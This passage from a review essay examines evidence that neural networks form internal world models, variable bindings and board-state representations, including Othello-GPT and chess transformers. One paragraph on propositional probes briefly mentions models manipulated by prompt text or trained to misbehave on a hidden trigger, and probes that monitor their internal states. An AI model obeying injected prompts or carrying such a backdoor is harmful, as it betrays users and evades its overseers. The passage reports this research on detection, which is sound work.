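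An experimenter who tested only the gap would have wrongly concluded that V-JEPA 2 understands support. The two IntPhys tests prevent this mistake because each ending is possible in one scene and impossible in another. A network whose prediction error was higher whenever an object stopped would score 50% on them, so such a bias can't explain V-JEPA's 98% on the older test. V-JEPA 2's activation vectors do contain some relevant information, since a linear classifier trained on them could tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 58% accuracy. The same classifier scored 49% when trained on the activations of a network that had learned to reconstruct pixels.

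### Predicting text and predicting consequences

V-JEPA comes from a research programme led by Yann LeCun, a co-author of the 2025 study. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports a talk in which LeCun said large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. He also said a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He has left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for a company that builds world models instead.

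In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun also proposed a system with a component that predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. The system could then compare several plans before acting. In LeCun's view, a network trained to continue text learns which words tend to follow, and this is a poor substitute for learning what an action would cause.

LeCun's opponents, such as Sutskever, think a network can learn enough about the world by predicting text. Text contains many descriptions of actions and their results. Developers now also train language models by rewarding them for completing tasks, so these models get feedback on what they do. The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports neither side, because it applies to any agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals, however it was trained.

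The physics tests give LeCun only modest support. V-JEPA clearly beat language models on the older tests, but on IntPhys 2 the best language model that Bordes and colleagues tried scored 56%, close to V-JEPA 2's 58%. Those models were from 2025. The tests also don't test his claim about action, because V-JEPA predicts what happens in a video without taking any actions itself.

Hristov and colleagues tested three networks that take actions as input. All three predicted worse when given the wrong action, so they were using the actions. They were also very sensitive to colour. In one of them, DINO-WM, a change of hue that left the physical situation the same raised the error about 16 times as much as a wrong action did.

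### Inside learned simulators

Engineers call a network like DINO-WM a world model because they trained it to predict what happens next, whether or not it contains a state that anybody can read. It might predict well by using many heuristics, or encode the state in a form that a linear probe can't find. Networks trained on planetary orbits have predicted them accurately without recovering the law of gravity.

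In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) looked for a readable state in IRIS and DIAMOND, two simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each screen into 16 symbols from a learned vocabulary, and a transformer predicts the next symbols. DIAMOND starts with random noise and gradually turns it into the next screen. Neither receives a list of objects, though both designs assume that an image has a two-dimensional layout.

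Zhang trained linear probes to predict the positions of the ball and paddle. In Breakout, the probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an *R*² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The vertical position was harder to predict, with an *R*² just under 0.6 in both. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the *R*² for the ball's position was about 0.97.

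In Breakout, the paddle's position and the score were almost perfectly readable from the simulators, but they were just as readable from the raw pixels. By Li and colleagues' definition, the simulators therefore did not learn to represent them. They did learn to represent the ball, since a linear probe on the pixels did worse than guessing the average. But most of what IRIS learned about the ball came from compressing single images, because its image encoder already reached 0.83 and the transformer that makes the predictions added only 0.02. In DIAMOND, the ball was linearly readable in the narrow middle of the network but unreadable in many other layers.

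To test whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang pushed its activation vectors along the direction the probe had found. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, which Zhang takes as evidence that the network uses the representation. This isn't convincing, because a larger push in almost any direction would probably do the same, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The experiment also measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

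Liu and Chen (2026) set a much stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their networks simulated two discs that move around a box and bounce off each other. Liu and Chen changed a network's internal state once, as if one disc had suddenly gained or lost some speed in one direction. The network then predicted the next 12 steps with no further input, and Liu and Chen compared its predictions with what a disc at the new speed would have done.

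The researchers first recorded how the network's 192-number state changed when it received an altered speed in the normal way. From 1,024 such changes they extracted the four main directions, then fitted a linear formula for how much of each direction to use for a requested edit. They tested the method on three newly trained networks, in cases with and without a collision. Two networks followed the intended path in at least 87% of cases of each kind. The third did so in 97% of the collision cases but only 71% of the others, which was below the required level. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks.

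This is good evidence that the network has a causal world model in Li and colleagues' sense, and that the model runs forward in time. The four directions can be used to edit this model, but after a single step about 97% of the edit's effect had spread to the rest of the state, so the network does not store speed separately in those four numbers.

Liu and Chen also tried to edit a disc's position. The predictions met their accuracy standard, but they did so equally well after a random edit or no edit, so the result did not show that the edit had worked.

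Their networks also had more built in than the others. They received each disc's position and speed as numbers, along with a label identifying the disc, and had a separate part of the internal state for each disc. They also trained on examples in which a disc's speed suddenly changed. The experiment therefore shows that a network can run a simulation from an edited state, but not that it would learn to identify discs or their speeds from pictures.

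## Tests of recombination and variable binding

Fodor and Pylyshyn supported their argument from systematicity with examples they expected readers to accept, not with experiments. To test a network for systematicity, an experimenter has to control exactly which combinations of words occur in its training data. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, did this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions, so "walk twice" means WALK WALK and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP.

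### Learning "jump" but not "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions, and the results depended heavily on which commands they left out of training. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. After training only on commands that needed 22 actions or fewer, the best network got 20.8% right on commands that needed more. In the test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, the training commands included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best got 1.2% right.

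The networks scored 90.3% on the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump". The action LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so training included it in many longer sequences. Even the successful networks made strange errors. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

The activation vectors help explain the failure with "jump". On a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, but no training command had a similarity above 0.15 to "jump". The vectors for "jump" and "walk" hardly overlapped, unlike the chimpanzee and gorilla patterns in Hinton and colleagues' example, so what the network learned about walking twice did not carry over to jumping.

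Perhaps the training data gave the networks no reason to represent "jump" like other verbs. English speakers know that jumping is an action that can be repeated, but for these networks "jump" was an arbitrary input that always occurred alone. To address this objection, Lake and Baroni added some commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training data. With eight of these commands, the best network got 38% of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88%. It could learn how the word combines, but it needed far more examples than a person who knows the rule for "twice" would.

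*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that researchers who rearranged familiar words in a follow-up study found considerably more systematic behaviour, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that a network that processed grammar and word meaning separately did much better than other recurrent networks. That result left open whether a standard network could succeed without such help from its designers.

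### Practice at recombining

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer but changed its training. In ordinary training on SCAN, every word has a fixed meaning, so a network can do well by learning how each word behaves separately. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), changes the meanings by using a different small invented language in each training episode. The network receives some worked examples in that language and a new instruction to carry out. Memorised meanings are useless in the next episode, so training favours weights that can work out meanings from the examples. The researchers then test the network on a new language without changing its weights.

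Lake and Baroni gave 25 people and the network the same invented language, in which words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means red and "lug" means blue, "dax fep" means three red circles and "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle then a red one. People gave the correct sequence 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. Both sometimes treated an operation such as "fep" as if it were a colour.

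The similarity in errors is less impressive than it looks because the researchers added such errors to the training answers at about the human rate. A symbolic model that was given the correct rules and made the same kinds of errors predicted people's answers about as well as MLC. MLC clearly beat that model only in a second task, in which people guessed the meanings without examples. For that task, the researchers had trained the network on other participants' guesses.

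The SCAN results are better evidence that practice can make a standard network systematic. To get them, Lake and Baroni swapped word meanings between episodes, which required a little knowledge of SCAN's structure. The table compares MLC with the same kind of transformer after ordinary training.

| What the training left out | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| A random set of commands | 100% | 99.98% |
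| Combinations with "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "around right" | 49% | 99.96% |
| Combinations with "opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |

MLC still got every command wrong in the test of longer action sequences, and it failed completely on new sentence structures in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the combination is new.

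This network had no built-in symbols, so its success counts against Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion about what networks can explain without them. A follower of Fodor could still fairly object to the origin of the systematicity, since the experimenters supplied it by making every practice language follow compositional rules. Lake and Baroni agree that children do not learn from thousands of artificial grammars. The result also makes the earlier failures less informative, because a transformer that scored under 1% with "jump" could solve the task after different training. Its low score was therefore not evidence of a limit in its design.

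SCAN is a poor test of recent language models, because they have already learned from English text what "jump twice" means and the commands have been public for years. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests of GPT-4 in 2023 suggested that systematicity was still a challenge, or at least an open question, but much stronger models have appeared since. Patterns of arbitrary words are harder to solve from memory. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave the openly available model Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and the beginning of a third, all in randomly chosen words. The model completed the third correctly 95% of the time.

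### Following a chain of assignments

Success with new combinations doesn't show how a network tracks which value belongs to which name. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied this in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, using a small transformer trained only on short programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a final question. For example, a program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and end with a question about the value of z. The network can find the answer, 8, by following the chain from z to q to b. Other lines form chains that lead elsewhere.

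The network learned in three stages. It first learned only to answer with a digit, and about 12% of its answers were right. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the network began to give the number from the first line, or sometimes the second. This heuristic worked fairly well because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later, accuracy rose above 99%, whatever the length of the chain.

To find the mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 in a program to another digit and recorded the activation vectors. They then ran the original program and replaced its vectors with the recorded ones, one position at a time. If the answer changed to the new digit, the vector at that position carried the value. In programs that the first-line heuristic could not solve, the value moved along the chain from the "8" to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and finally to the question.

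Attention heads do this copying. A transformer layer contains several heads, each of which compares the vector at one position with those at earlier positions and copies information from the ones that match. One head helped with both the second and third steps of the chain, which suggests that the network reuses the same operation for different variables.

The vector at the right-hand side of an assignment contained both the number and the name of the variable on the left, in separate subspaces. When Wu and colleagues swapped only one of these parts between two programs, the answer changed as predicted 92% of the time for the number and 87% for the name. Such a vector does the same job as the record a conventional computer uses to keep a dot's two coordinates together.

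The researchers also trained linear probes to read the values of all the variables from the single vector at the end of each line. The best probe got only 31% of the assigned values right. Wu and colleagues infer that the network tracks only the relevant variables, but this is doubtful. Information in this transformer flows only forward through the text, and the question comes last, so the vector at the end of a line cannot depend on which chain the question is about. More likely, the program's state is spread over the positions of its lines. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-70B, whose vector at the last position did not encode the contents of all the boxes in a story. A probe that reads only one vector can therefore miss a world model spread over several positions.

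The mechanism also worked on chains of up to 13 steps, although the training programs had chains of at most four steps. In a program of the usual length, a 13-step chain leaves only three lines for distractors, so the longest chains may be easier than they seem. The network also kept the first-line heuristic, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the answer was on the first line of a program much shorter or longer than usual. On programs of the usual length, it was over 99.9% accurate, so nobody could have detected the heuristic from its answers.

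### Binding by shared tags

Language models must solve the same problem in ordinary sentences. If a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a model has to match Bob with Thailand to answer that he lives in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model marks each pair with a shared tag, called a binding ID. In their account, the vector at "Alice" is the sum of a vector for Alice and one for the first tag, and the vector at "France" likewise combines France with the first tag. Bob and Thailand get the second tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country that has his tag.

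To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts. They then added this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand", which should exchange the countries' tags without changing the countries. In the model LLaMA-30B, accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99% to 0%. It also fell to 0% when they exchanged only the people's tags. When they exchanged both, the pairs matched again and accuracy was 97%. Changes in random directions had almost no effect.

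The evidence is unusually strong because the hypothesis predicted both the failure and the recovery. Changing the words' positions made little difference, so the binding IDs do not simply record position. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from two families, and IDs from one task also worked in others. They also found that a model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

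Smolensky's method binds by multiplication, but addition is enough here because the transformer keeps a separate vector for each word, so the tags for Alice and Bob are never added together. A vision model that summarises a whole image in one vector cannot separate objects this way. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) tested whether such a vector in DINOv2 shows which features belong to the same object. Linear probes did worst, while probes that could also multiply pairs of numbers in the vector recovered most of the information, as expected if the model binds features by something like multiplication.

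Later work suggests that language models use more than a single tag for binding. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that each attribute has two indices, one for the person and one for the relation, like the row and column of a table. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that in nine models, retrieving an item by its place in the order worked well near the beginning and end of a text but became unreliable in the middle. The models also used the name of the item's partner and a direct pointer to the item.

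### Reading out who has which property

If a model marks words that belong together, a researcher should be able to read its tags and reconstruct what the text says. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this for short passages about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Their method has three steps:

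1. Linear probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods at each position in the text.
2. For each country, occupation or food, a program finds the name whose vector is most similar in the subspace that contains the tags.
3. The program writes down each pair as a logical statement, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They measured accuracy by dividing the number of statements that the readout and the truth shared by the number that appeared in either. If each contains six statements and they share five, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. The readout scored within 10% of asking the model directly.

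The readout matched the passage better than the model's answers did in three situations: when text in the prompt manipulated the model, when its developers had trained it to misbehave in response to a trigger, and when gender bias affected its answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often have a faithful world model but fail to express it.

The conclusion is reasonable for these passages, but the logical notation makes the readout look richer than it is. The probes never detect the relation "lives in". The program infers it from the fact that Italy is a country, because every country in the passages is one where someone lives. It would presumably produce the same statement from a passage stating that Greg had never been to Italy. The passages also state each fact, so the readout shows that the model keeps track of what the text states, but not that it represents those statements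 as true.

### Abstract variables

Binding IDs connect particular words, while a rule such as "repeat the first word" has to work for any word. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B a task in which every sequence followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. For example, if a prompt contained "cup road cup", "lamp fish lamp" and then "tree door", the correct next word would be "tree". Psychologists had earlier used such patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules.

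Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of attention head, which act one after another:

- **Symbol abstraction heads** look back from the third word of each example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on mainly the matching word's place in the example, which works as the variable A or B.
- **Symbolic induction heads** use the completed examples to predict which variable comes next.
- **Retrieval heads** find the word that has this variable in the unfinished example and output it.

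To separate variables from words, the researchers compared prompts in which the same word played different roles. The last "cup" is an A in "cup road cup" and a B in "road cup cup". Copying the outputs of the first two kinds of head from one prompt to the other moved the model toward the answer for the source prompt's pattern. When the researchers disabled the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled other heads in the same layers, it fell to zero only after they had disabled almost all of them.

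The heads clearly matter, but this task cannot show that they represent variables. The third word is an A exactly when the pattern is ABA, so a head could produce the same results by signalling "copy the first word" or "copy the second". That would require only a switch between two learned options, not a variable that can be used in any rule.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the same patterns to find out where such mechanisms come from. They shifted the activation vector at the third word by the average difference between the two patterns and counted how often the answer switched to the other pattern's. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the answer never switched when the network first became accurate, but with 500 or more it almost always did, so varied training data were important. Attention was not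 necessary, because the answer also switched every time in a plain layered network. The transformers reproduced only the first of the three kinds of head and applied the pattern in a different way.

In another experiment, half of the words occurred only as A in training and the other half only as B. The networks still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, but the intervention rarely switched their answers. When Li and Webb swapped the two groups' roles, networks trained on 100 words failed, while those trained on 10,000 succeeded. The plain network also succeeded, although Bowers had described networks that failed when a familiar letter appeared in a new position. But its inputs were always five words long, and nobody knows how it solves the task.

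High accuracy on new combinations can therefore come from different mechanisms. A behavioural test can only rule out shortcuts that someone has thought of, by including cases where the shortcut would give the wrong answer, such as swapped roles or programs of unusual length.

### Symbols, approximations or switches

Binding IDs are the strongest candidates for symbols. Feng and Steinhardt could change a country's binding ID without changing the country, and the same IDs work with different names. Binding IDs therefore show discrete constituents and role-filler independence, two properties of a language-like format. On Aydede's broad definition, this is enough for a small language of thought. The vector for Alice also has its own position in the text, so Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that tensor products have no real parts applies less here. But the transformer doesn't have to learn that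 separation, because its input is already divided into words or pieces of words. It learns to connect symbols that it receives, which is easier than forming them from a picture.

There is also good evidence that the mechanisms only approximate symbolic processing. The outputs of Yang and colleagues' first two kinds of head still contain some information about the particular words, so the variables are not fully abstract. Binding IDs form a continuous range, and a model distinguishes two of them less reliably when they are close together. Unlike these models, a computer does not confuse neighbouring memory addresses or fail to retrieve what is stored in the middle of its memory. Yang and colleagues point out that people's reasoning also depends on what they are reasoning about, so human thought may be approximately symbolic as well.

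For the ABA and ABB patterns, it is plausible that the networks only route information and switch between two learned responses, and that the symbols exist only in the researchers' descriptions. This is much less plausible for Wu and colleagues' network, which also answered correctly when they withheld a tenth of the combinations of variable and number from training. That network binds variables in most programs but uses a positional shortcut in others. A purely symbolic description would therefore predict most of its answers, but not its failures when the answer is on the first line of a short program. For the language models, approximate symbols fit the evidence best, since their tags and variables can be exchanged like symbols but become unreliable in ways that a symbolic program's would not.

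## Reading and changing the board state in game-trained networks

The networks in the binding experiments had to track a few names and values. A board game is a larger test of the same ability, because a network may have to track 64 squares at once. A short program can compute the correct board after every move, so researchers can compare what they read from the activation vectors with the true position, square by square.

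### How a probe works

Suppose a network has activation vectors of 512 numbers, and a square can be empty, black or white. A linear probe for that square is *p* = softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the activation vector and *W* is a 3 × 512 table of weights. Multiplying *x* by *W* gives three scores, each a weighted sum of the 512 activations. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

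To fit the probe, researchers record activation vectors from many games and adjust *W* until the probabilities match the correct boards, keeping the network's own weights fixed. They then test the probe on new games.

A successful probe shows that the activation vectors contain the information, but the network may not use it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that they could read the board of the game Othello from a one-layer network, but that only deeper networks used it to predict moves. To test whether a network uses the board, researchers intervene by changing the activation vector until the probe gives a different board, then check whether the predicted moves fit that board.

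### A board decoded from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

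In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists. The games consisted of random legal moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the symbols for B4 and C4 showed that these squares are adjacent. Its only training task was to predict the next symbol.

On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It could not have memorised the games, because there are far too many. To check this further, the researchers trained another network after removing all games with one particular opening move, out of four possible. This network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

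Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got at least 20% of the squares wrong, only a little better than the 27% for a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, which is a small network with one intermediate layer, got only 1.7% wrong, against about 26% for the same kind of probe on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

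However, a nonlinear probe can perform some computation itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe, rather than Othello-GPT, may have computed the board. Othello-GPT might just keep an orderly record of the moves, from which the probe, itself a small network, could work out the position. The comparison with random weights doesn't rule this out, since a random network may scramble the record.

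The intervention is better evidence. Li and colleagues left the weights alone and used gradient descent to change the activation vector *x*. Each step replaced *x* with *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board and *α* is the step size. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise bring back information about the original board.

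If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The average was 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors, so with the edit the network got about one move wrong in every 17 boards.

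They also tried boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT can't have learned the right answers for these boards from its training games, so this result is hard to explain unless the model works out legal moves from something like an internal board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe worked when they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. In the best layer, the linear probe classified 99.6% of the squares correctly, slightly more than the nonlinear probe did with black and white labels.

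The choice of labels matters because a disc's colour depends on both whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours". If black's turn and "mine" are each +1, and white's turn and "yours" are each −1, the disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can only add weighted inputs, so it cannot compute the colour from these two numbers, whereas a nonlinear probe can. The bits *a* and *ab* in Zhang, Chen and Chen's theorem have the same relationship.

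Labeling discs "mine" and "yours" also simplifies the network's task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players and the network can use the same weights on every turn. The researchers had assumed that black and white were the natural categories, which for a while led them to the wrong conclusion about the format of the board representation.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the Othello probes with a floor, the accuracy one can reach by assuming that no disc has ever flipped, and a ceiling, the accuracy that the full input allows. The original linear probe, for black and white, scored below the floor. The probe for "mine" and "yours" covered 92% of the distance from the floor to the ceiling, so the activation vectors must contain information about the flips.

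The linear format also makes editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector to the activations in each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with Li and colleagues' more complicated method. When they erased discs by adding the "empty" vector, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello variants with different rules. They used vectors from one game's probe to edit the board in another game, and this worked nearly as well as using the second game's own vectors, even where the two sets of vectors were only moderately similar. Low similarity between probe directions is therefore weak evidence that a network uses separate representations.

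### Other language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 3% and 6%. Pretraining on human language didn't help, and it often made the results worse when the models were trained on fewer games.

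Yuan and Søgaard were also dissatisfied with probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network's representations relate to one another. Instead, they looked for a linear map that turned one network's activation vectors into another's. For random games, the similarity after mapping ranged from 0.73 to 0.97, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes gave.

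This comparison is weaker evidence, if anything. The networks had trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage about a quarter to more than a third of their predicted moves in random games were illegal, so they can't all have had an accurate board and used it properly. The comparison also used the last layer, which has to encode the predicted move, so two networks that had learned the same statistics about moves could look alike without either representing the board.

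### Chess from human games

Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on an Othello network trained on games between people, which cover the possible positions less evenly than random games do. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the collection of human games was too small. He trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games, 120 times as many as in the Othello collection. The networks received the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicted it one character at a time.

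The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at level 0. It wasn't repeating its training data, since in a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

Each chess square is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece from either side, which makes 13 possible states. Karvonen's linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes on a network with random weights got 75%, because many squares are empty and even a poor probe looks fairly accurate.

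To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square from the network's activations. He left the written game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 41% to 92%. Without the edit, most of the illegal moves were moves of the missing piece.

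After the edit, 14.6% of the network's moves were illegal on the original board, compared with 8% on the edited board. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, for example when another piece moved onto the empty square. Discouraging the network from moving the removed piece could explain part of the improvement, but it would not explain these moves. As an unintended side effect, the edit made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

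Karvonen also found information in the network about the players' skill, which isn't part of the board state. A linear probe distinguished players with Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength) below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69% for a random network. Estimating the players' skill helps a network predict human moves, much as estimating the machine's hidden state helps the predictor in the two-state example.

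The network's estimate of player skill affected how well it played. Karvonen calculated the average difference between activations in games by strong and weak players, then added it to the network's activations or subtracted it from them. In games that started with 20 random moves, adding it raised the larger network's win rate from 17% to 43%. A likely reason is that the random opening made both players look weak, so the network predicted weak moves until the edit changed its estimate.

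### Training a network to represent the state

In all these experiments, the board representation was a by-product of predicting moves. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, tested the effect of training it directly. Their transformers received the colours of a scrambled Rubik's cube and had to produce the moves to solve it. The input never included the colours after each move, so the network had to keep track of them itself.

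One group of networks learned only to predict the moves of shortest solutions. A second first learned to predict the colour of every square during random sequences of moves, and then learned to solve cubes. A third learned both tasks at the same time. Linear probes decoded the cube's state more accurately from the second and third groups than from the first. When the researchers changed the networks' internal representation to that of a different cube state, the second and third groups also switched more often to a move that was good for the new state.

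The researchers then used reinforcement learning. A network tried each cube several times, and training made the attempts that solved it more likely. The table gives the percentage of ordinary 3 × 3 × 3 cubes that the networks solved with at most three moves more than necessary.

| What the network learned to predict | Half of the data | All of the data | Half, then reinforcement learning on the rest |
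|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Colours first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

The networks trained on colours performed better before reinforcement learning and gained more from it. Those that learned both tasks together used the same cubes and solutions as those that learned only moves, so extra practice material can't explain their advantage. However, they also received the correct colours during training.

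Gupta and colleagues also varied the amount of colour training in 41 networks for each size of cube. The correlation between probe accuracy and the improvement from reinforcement learning was 0.80 for the small 2 × 2 × 2 cube and 0.35 for the ordinary one. Without the networks that had the poorest representations, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84. These correlations don't prove that a more readable state caused the improvement, because more colour training could also have helped in other ways. When the researchers divided a fixed amount of data between colour training and solving practice, the best split usually gave only about an eighth to colour training.

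These results also suggest that a good world model does not always form on its own. In networks trained briefly on moves alone, probes read the small cube's colours with only 39% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing among six colours. Those networks could solve hardly any cubes. When networks were trained on colours first, the best one solved 38% after reinforcement learning. Random Othello games may be an unusually favourable case, since nearly every disc can affect which moves are legal.

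### A board computed by local rules

A probe can show that Othello-GPT represents the board state without showing how the model computes it. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined the model's individual units and found many narrow rules instead of one general procedure for flipping discs. One unit in an early layer roughly follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

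This is a sensible guess, because a new disc on A4 often captures the discs beside it. The guess is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the network's representation of the board. The same arrangement elsewhere on the board does not activate the unit, even though the rules of Othello treat it the same way.

Other units connect the board to the predicted moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, such as a row of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the far end. In three of the later layers, the researchers found units that detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. In most of the later layers, switching off one of these units lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. Other units responded mostly to the move number, which helps because corners and edges become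 available late in the game.

Lin and colleagues called their work an interim report and couldn't rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later automated the search by fitting if-then rules about the board to each unit.

The network's behaviour late in the game also suggests a mixture of methods. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Editing the board still worked at this stage, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves increases during the game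 and reaches about 7% by move 58.

Most of these findings are not evidence against a world model, although they are sometimes presented that way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition allows a network to compute the state by any method, as long as a simple map can recover it. The rules in Othello-GPT mostly combine to produce an accurate board, which other rules then use, whereas a lookup table of moves would have no intermediate board.

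Othello-GPT has separate versions of the disc-flipping rule for different places on the board. This counts against the stronger claim that it has learned the rules of Othello in the general form a person would use. A person needs only one flipping rule and can apply it to any square, or to a larger board, whereas Othello-GPT would presumably have to learn new versions for new squares. It may also fail in rare positions where several of its guesses are wrong at once. Behavioural tests with unusual moves have exposed serious weaknesses in Othello networks trained on championship games.

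A person can follow a game of Othello by updating the previous board after each move, but a transformer can't do this for a whole game, because each layer can read only what lower layers produced at earlier positions. If the network completes the board for move 20 in its sixth layer, the sixth layer at move 21 cannot use it. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it has to reconstruct most of the board directly from the list of moves. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post argues that many rules working in parallel may be close to the best solution under this constraint.

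### Control tasks

The concern that a probe can learn a task itself, rather than read out information the network already represents, predates Othello-GPT. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) explained that a probe's results depend on the probe's own ability to learn as well as on the representations it is given. They studied probes for grammatical facts, such as whether a word in a sentence is a noun or a verb.

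Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task that no language model could have learned. The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 97% would be weak evidence that the language model encodes the real labels.

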